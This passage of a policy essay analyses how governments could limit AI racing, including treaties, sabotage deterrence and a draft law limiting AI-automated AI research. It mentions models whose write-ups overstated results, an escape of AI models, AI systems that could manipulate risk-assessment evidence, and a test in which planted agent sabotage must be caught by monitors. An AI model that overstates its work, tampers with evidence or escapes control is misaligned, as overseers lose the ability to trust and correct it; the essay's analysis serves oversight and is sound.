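A law that applied to every developer would solve most of these problems, because obeying a statute is not conspiring with rivals. The legislature would also choose the speed, which answers Karpf's objection. Amodei asked for such a law on pace in his second essay, in November. Until Congress passes one, the safest course for a developer is to slow down on its own, say so publicly and see whether the others follow, as the soldiers did in the trenches. But the September lawsuit treats public statements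 as the agreement itself, so even this may not be entirely safe.

### Conditional treaties

Governments can make agreements that would be illegal between companies. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which developers could train a model above a compute threshold only with rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. This treaty is less strict than MIRI's draft, which would ban the largest training runs outright.

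The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin oversight at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. One of those proposals also adds a third, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above which nobody could build models.

A network of national institutes would have trouble using its power to pause. Since current tests cannot certify a system as safe, the network would usually have to decide on ambiguous evidence. If the American members voted to stop a Chinese training run on such evidence, Beijing would suspect them of trying to win the AI race. One remedy is to agree in advance on a test whose result would be hard to dispute, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

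### When the limit should end

Rivals are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it could end, but each way of ending it causes problems. A fixed date is clear, but it gives everyone a reason to prepare for the race that follows. The limits in the Iran nuclear deal had such dates, and Trump cited the dates when he withdrew the United States from the deal. A technical condition, such as proof that people can control advanced AI, fits the limit's purpose better, but nobody can yet say what would count as proof. A vote leaves the decision to governments that may want opposite results.

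A treaty could combine these approaches. It would set a fixed initial period and immediately create an organisation to work out the conditions for safe development before that period ended. Governments could then sign without first settling the hardest scientific question. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a somewhat similar structure. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

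The treaty also has to settle what happens if the organisation fails to agree on conditions. If the limit then lapses, any government that wants to race can obstruct the work until the deadline passes. If the limit stays, a government that fears a permanent ban may refuse to sign. The 1991 agreement that bans mining in Antarctica keeps the ban by default. Any of its main members can ask for a review from 2048, but they cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force. The snapback procedure for Iran similarly let UN sanctions return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

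Most governments would also insist on a right to leave in an emergency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb less than four years later. For AI, three months might be enough for a government to turn a hidden lead into a decisive one. A longer notice period, with inspections continuing until it ended, would give the others more time to respond.

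### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state will sabotage a rival it sees making a bid for AI dominance. It could begin by spying, then disrupt training with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe states are already in this stand-off, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

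The threat of sabotage addresses the main weakness of the repeated game, which is that ordinary retaliation comes after the crossing and is too late if the crosser has already won. Sabotage is meant to stop the crosser before it wins. If T (the payoff from crossing alone) is 20, R (the payoff from mutual restraint) is 3, and successful sabotage leaves the crosser with nothing, crossing is worth less than restraint once the chance of success exceeds 85 percent, even for a state that gives the future no weight.

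That is a demanding figure, and critics doubt that states could reach it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem, because a rival has to notice a bid for dominance in time and recognise it as one. Spies can count data centres, but the decisive advance might come from a better algorithm running on computers that everyone already knew about. A state might also mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance and attack it.

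The trigger for an attack is also vague, because a bid for dominance consists of many small improvements, none of which clearly justifies one. A rival could therefore advance in steps too small to provoke an attack. An AI company's government has no good way to reassure rivals, since the data centres that might train a dominant AI also serve banks and hospitals.

Critics' other main objection is escalation. Cold War deterrence threatened retaliation for an attack, but MAIM requires a state to attack first, probably on uncertain evidence and possibly on a nuclear power's soil. If a government doubts that its rival would go that far, the threat is less likely to deter it, but if it believes the threat, it has reason to hide its data centres, harden them or strike first.

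Sabotage bought time against the nuclear programmes of Iran and Iraq, though probably less than its planners hoped. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger secret programme to build a bomb. A delay might be worth more in AI, where six months is a long time, but only if the attacker used it to negotiate a limit or make AI safer.

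MAIM is more convincing as an explanation of why a government should worry about racing than as a system to rely on. Fear of sabotage could help bring rivals to an agreement, and the inspections in that agreement would make it less likely that one attacks another by mistake.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a limit

Incentives are the first reason to doubt that the United States and China will reach an enforceable agreement. Chatham House argues that the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry internationally when it could regulate at home, and that it would currently rather not regulate at all. China objects to the inspections that an enforceable agreement would need. Private investors reportedly put $110 billion into American AI in 2025, and total Chinese investment was forecast at $98 billion, so both countries have a lot of money committed to going faster.

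Their leaders' statements mostly fit this account. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation of AI in Shenzhen two months later. Xi Jinping sounded more willing to cooperate, telling Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But he offered no limit on what Chinese developers may build, and it is easy for the country that is behind to call for coordination.

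The case for a limit rests on shared danger. An AI that escaped human control would threaten both countries, as would terrorists who used one to make a weapon. "Both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, although she thinks their rivalry makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

The danger's effect on each government depends on how likely that government thinks it is. Suppose T is 20, k is 1 and a disaster would do 100 in damage. A government that sees a 2 percent chance of disaster in each period of crossing needs a δ of 0.79 to hold back. At 10 percent, it needs only 0.37. Each government has to meet its own condition, so a high estimate by one cannot make up for a low estimate by the other. Shared evidence could therefore do more to sustain a limit than another threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen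 summit that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This modest step could bring their estimates closer together.

Chatham House thinks that a durable system may emerge only from a crisis that makes inaction worse than cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had that effect. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the following June and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August. The two governments had been equally frightened, though, and both knew what had nearly happened. An AI disaster might be harder to interpret. If a Chinese model shut down an American power grid, many people in Washington would call it an attack and demand faster development. The escape of OpenAI's models in July led several companies to promise more caution, but neither Washington nor Beijing accepted a limit in response.

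Some researchers would act before a crisis. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Unlike an unconditional pause, this plan does not depend on China's goodwill. However, the United States would lose part of its lead for an offer that China may refuse, and Chinese developers could use the talks to catch up.

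Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants slower AI development at home, talks with China and continued export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The chip controls protect that advantage, but they also make China less willing to cooperate. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026), analysts say that new American curbs on AI chips would test the two countries' fragile détente.

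Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the United States might be able to gain some of that time by giving up part of its lead. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so China would probably have to slow down too.

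## A worked case: a limit on AI systems that automate AI research

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far to slow AI development, but both want to slow the use of AI to build better AI. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so improve their own successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build an even better one.

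On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect asked governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the text, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The signatories mainly object that AI companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority with enforcement powers would make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and publish their findings.

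The signatories did not propose a threshold or a penalty, or define "safely". *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for an immediate limit but was no more specific. Brakel was policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which had signed the statement.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had two thresholds for automated research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the higher one if it could produce, in one year, as much progress as two years at the average rate from 2018 to 2024.

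Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in methods. It estimated that training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and better techniques after the main training run another 3-fold, though the last figure was an informal guess. The product is about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

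The lower threshold soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold and kept only the higher one.

Anthropic then rewrote the higher threshold twice. In April, it specified that AI capabilities as a whole had to improve twice as fast as the 2018–2024 average, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. In July, it replaced that average with the fastest pace it had seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling. A model now also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

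The choice of baseline can matter more than any measurement error. The research group Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A developer that doubled its 2024–2025 pace would therefore be improving nearly four times as fast as the industry did before April 2024.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew their lines elsewhere. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model is rated "high" if it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is rated "critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model reaches the first of two levels if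 it has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". It reaches the second if it can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost.

### Doubled progress and faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Suppose computation and better algorithms each multiply effective compute by 3 every year, for 9-fold growth in total. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth a year. If computation still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

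Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experimental computation matter about equally. If so, tripling algorithmic progress without more computation takes nine times (3 × 3) as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the necessary speed-up today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. A trigger set at doubled researcher productivity, the reading Anthropic ruled out in April, would have fired much earlier than one set at doubled progress.

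By the same arithmetic, AI can greatly speed up research while still failing at parts of it. If AI did 90 percent of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would finish ten times as fast. A company could therefore double its pace of progress with models that cannot replace any of its staff.

### Whether anyone has crossed a threshold

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and conducted about 15 interviews there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other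 reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the whole concept, and notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares. The timing is a fair reason for caution, because fast progress is good news for investors. But METR took no payment for the work, and it published findings that were awkward for Anthropic.

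One of those findings concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version, but wrote in the private version that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

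In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had done so. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, had already concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The signatories' charge is therefore right about who sets and judges the limit, but less fair about measurement, because Anthropic let METR take part. Anthropic measured poorly when it worked alone. In its February report, it relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

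Evidence from other companies is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" and aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

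Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 got 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen information about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

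METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. That is more than the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "critical" definition, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Ability does not necessarily improve at the same rate as loss falls, and METR's figure does not separate AI's contribution from that of more computation or better data.

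| Threshold | Evidence for a crossing | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: replaces an entry-level researcher | OpenAI says it has an automated intern | OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Anthropic, July 2026: progress doubles | METR's estimate of 1.9, and Anthropic's own declaration | 1.4 when METR includes other developers |
| Anthropic, July 2026: replaces all research staff | None | Epoch AI's invention test |
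| OpenAI, "critical": a new generation in a fifth of the time | Loss falling seven times as fast | OpenAI has declared no such speed-up, and loss is not the same as ability |
| Google DeepMind: progress substantially faster | METR's estimate for a rival | No figure to compare with |

A government that adopted one of these thresholds would, by choosing its wording, also be deciding whether the limit counts as crossed. Simple counts of output are even worse. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. The problem may also grow, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

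### A draft line

The table drafts a national law that other countries could copy. Its figures are starting points for negotiation.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Pace trigger | Over the past 12 months, the developer's models improved at least twice as fast as the leading developers' models did from March 2024 to October 2025 |
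| Approval trigger | An AI system starts a training run above 10^24 FLOP that no named employee has approved |
| Judge | Three evaluators, whom a public authority draws by lot from an approved list and pays from a levy on all covered developers |
| Evidence | Secret tests of every model that does AI research, computing records and private interviews with staff. The judge publishes an estimate of the pace each quarter, with a 95 percent interval, and decides on redactions. Withholding evidence counts as a crossing |
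| First consequence | If the upper end of the interval is 2 or more, the developer waits 30 days before using each new model for AI research |
| Escalation | If the lower end is 2 or more, or after an unapproved run, the developer may not train a stronger model, and a person must approve every experiment. If it carries on, chip and cloud suppliers must stop serving it |
| Appeal | A separate panel decides within 30 days. The consequence stays in force meanwhile, and the state compensates a developer that wins |
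| Exit | The 30-day waits end after two quarters with the upper end below 2. The stricter limits end when the developer passes a sabotage test. Legislators review the law after two years, but it continues unless they repeal it |

The pace trigger has one threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, but two standards of proof. The mild consequence applies if the judge cannot rule out a doubling, and the severe one applies if the judge has shown it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2, so Anthropic would have to wait 30 days with each new model but could keep training.

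That 30-day wait would slow a developer's research, but not by much. If the developer normally moved its research to a new model every 90 days and did nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take 120 days and the pace of research would fall by a quarter. In practice, it would keep working with the previous model and lose less. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily.

Unlike Anthropic's version, the pace trigger does not require automation to be the cause of faster progress. The signatories fear that AI will advance faster than the institutions meant to control it, and that could happen whatever the cause. Causes are also hard to prove, and Anthropic redacted the reasons METR gave for its view of them. A developer that had only bought more chips could still make that case on appeal, but it would have to supply the evidence.

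The sabotage test defines "safely" in a way that someone can check. The judge would secretly plant 300 attempts by AI agents to corrupt research code or training data, and the developer's monitoring would have to catch them all. A monitor that missed 1 percent of such attempts would have about a 5 percent chance of passing. The test's weakness is that a very capable model might devise sabotage that no evaluator had thought of.

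### A company that crosses in secret

In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal system that appeared stronger than its best released model and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A less candid company might leave such a model off the list it gave the judge.

The judge could find out in three main ways. Declared work might not account for all the computation the company's chips had done, an employee might talk, or the next model on the list might be suspiciously good. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing the company, the chance that at least one did would be 78 percent.

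Suppose the chance of exposure, p, is 0.78, the chance of punishment after exposure, q, is 0.8, and the risk of wrongful punishment, r, is 0.05. To satisfy the inequality (pq − r)C > G, the penalty C must exceed about 1.7 times the gain G. If a secret lead were worth $10 billion, the company would have to expect a loss of more than $17 billion. No existing fine is nearly that large, so the draft relies on cutting off the company's access to chips and cloud services.

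Detection would get harder as AI takes over research, because the computing records may pass through AI systems. Anthropic warns in its policy that such systems could manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment, so the judge should compare the records with readings from power meters that no AI agent can alter.

The draft would probably deter a company that wanted a modest advantage, but it would be much less likely to deter one that expected a decisive lead within a few months.

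### A company that stops just short

A developer that aimed for a measured pace of 1.99 would still face the first consequence under the draft, because the upper end of the interval has to be below 2. In METR's estimate, the upper end was about one and a half times the central figure. With uncertainty that large, a developer would have to keep its central estimate below about 1.4. If better data brought the upper end to within 10 percent of the central figure, the central estimate could go up to 1.8, so the developer would gain from giving the judge good data.

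A developer already subject to the waits has a reason to withhold evidence, because doing so keeps the interval wide and its lower end below 2. Withholding evidence therefore has to count as crossing the line.

A developer that really held its pace to 1.4 would have slowed down, which is the purpose of the limit. The harder problem is that a developer could game the tests to look slower than it is. The judge could reduce this risk by testing the exact model version that the developer's agents use, on the developer's own machines, and checking whether it performs as well on the agents' ordinary work as on the tests.

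The approval trigger is easier to get around. A company could split one large training run into several just below 10^24 FLOP, or have an employee approve hundreds of runs without reading the plans. The judge could add up the compute of related runs and ask approvers to explain a random sample of their decisions. Even so, an approver can understand a plan and still approve whatever the AI recommends.

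### A state that refuses inspection

Suppose several countries adopt the draft and another refuses to admit evaluators. Refusal counts as crossing the red line, so the adopting countries can restrict its access to chips, cloud services and their markets, though such penalties would probably not make the United States or China comply. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says Anthropic has understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling self-improving AI.

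The remaining countries would have to decide whether to keep their own limit. They could still test any models the refusing country's developers released, and use satellites to count its data centres. If those models stayed six months behind, members could wait 30 days and still be ahead. They could agree in advance to shorten the wait to 14 days if the gap closed, while still requiring a person to approve every large run. This would be better than abandoning the limit at the first refusal, but it would not restrain the country that refused.

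Game theory offers limited help here. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses how one party should decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI) when another faces the same choice. He also argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. A government that cannot predict what RSI would lead to cannot assign reliable payoffs to those outcomes, and rivals with different guesses may each think the other is bluffing.

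### Whether the change is too gradual

Critics can object that nothing in particular happens when the pace of progress doubles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects RSI to come through many compounding improvements to models, tools and the ways agents work together. It finds no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the same institute, asks how to tell RSI apart from routine AI development. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in RSI refers to, which is a reasonable question because people, models and the company's computers all contribute to the next model.

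The draft avoids part of this difficulty because the judge only has to measure a pace, not decide whether it amounts to RSI. Legislators regularly set limits on gradual quantities such as speed and pollution. But the threshold of 2 is still arbitrary. Unlike the 14-day limit on embryo research, which roughly coincides with the appearance of the primitive streak, it has no natural marker to support it, and developers would lobby for 2.5. Fixing the baseline dates in law would at least stop them from moving the line by redefining normal progress, as Anthropic did in July.

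### What slower research would cost

Faster AI research could bring new medicines and better defences against cyberattacks sooner, and might also help researchers make AI safe. A delay postpones these benefits, and people who would have benefited in the meantime lose out.

The first consequence is therefore narrow. For 30 days, a developer could not use a new model for AI research, but it could still sell the model to hospitals and software companies. The escalation would cost the developer far more, but it would apply only after strong evidence of doubled progress or after an unapproved run. If safety research were exempt, a developer could describe much of its work as safety, because the same agents and experiments often serve both safety and capabilities research.

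Anthropic itself accepts that slower development could be worth the drawbacks. In June the company wrote that gaining more time to deal with the technology's implications, if possible, "would likely be a good thing", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The dispute is more about whether a limit would slow everyone or only those who obeyed it.

### Whether the line is already behind us

Anthropic says it has met its own threshold, so the signatories may be asking governments to prevent something that has already begun. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report similarly and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction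 to taking effect, so even a quick legislature might act too late.

The draft is meant to work even if some developers have already passed the first threshold. The waiting periods could begin on the day the law took effect, and developers would probably not have reached the stricter limits yet. This turns much of the demand from compellence into deterrence, as Netanyahu's red line did.

If progress doubled again before the law passed, governments would have to make companies stop work already under way. Epoch AI's results give some reason to think there is more time than that, since models that cannot yet invent a good training method still depend on people for ideas. But a government would lose little by preparing early, because the waits end automatically if the pace falls.

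### The contrast with nuclear launch

By contrast, a ban on AI control of nuclear launch can be stated without a baseline or confidence interval. No AI system may decide to fire a nuclear weapon, a principle the United States and China accepted in 2024. Almost everyone understands this rule immediately.

Inspecting nuclear command systems would be far harder, because they are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets and the difference between a computer that advises an officer and one that acts without him could be a few lines of software. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, and the public did not learn of it until the early 1990s. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Even a perfect inspection of the software could not show whether an officer with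 five minutes to decide would overrule the machine.

The nuclear ban may hold anyway, because leaders have little reason to give up their most important decision. The main reason they might is fear that an attack would leave no time or no one to respond. But a developer that automates its research can expect to gain an advantage every day, so a limit on automated research depends much more on someone being able to check compliance.
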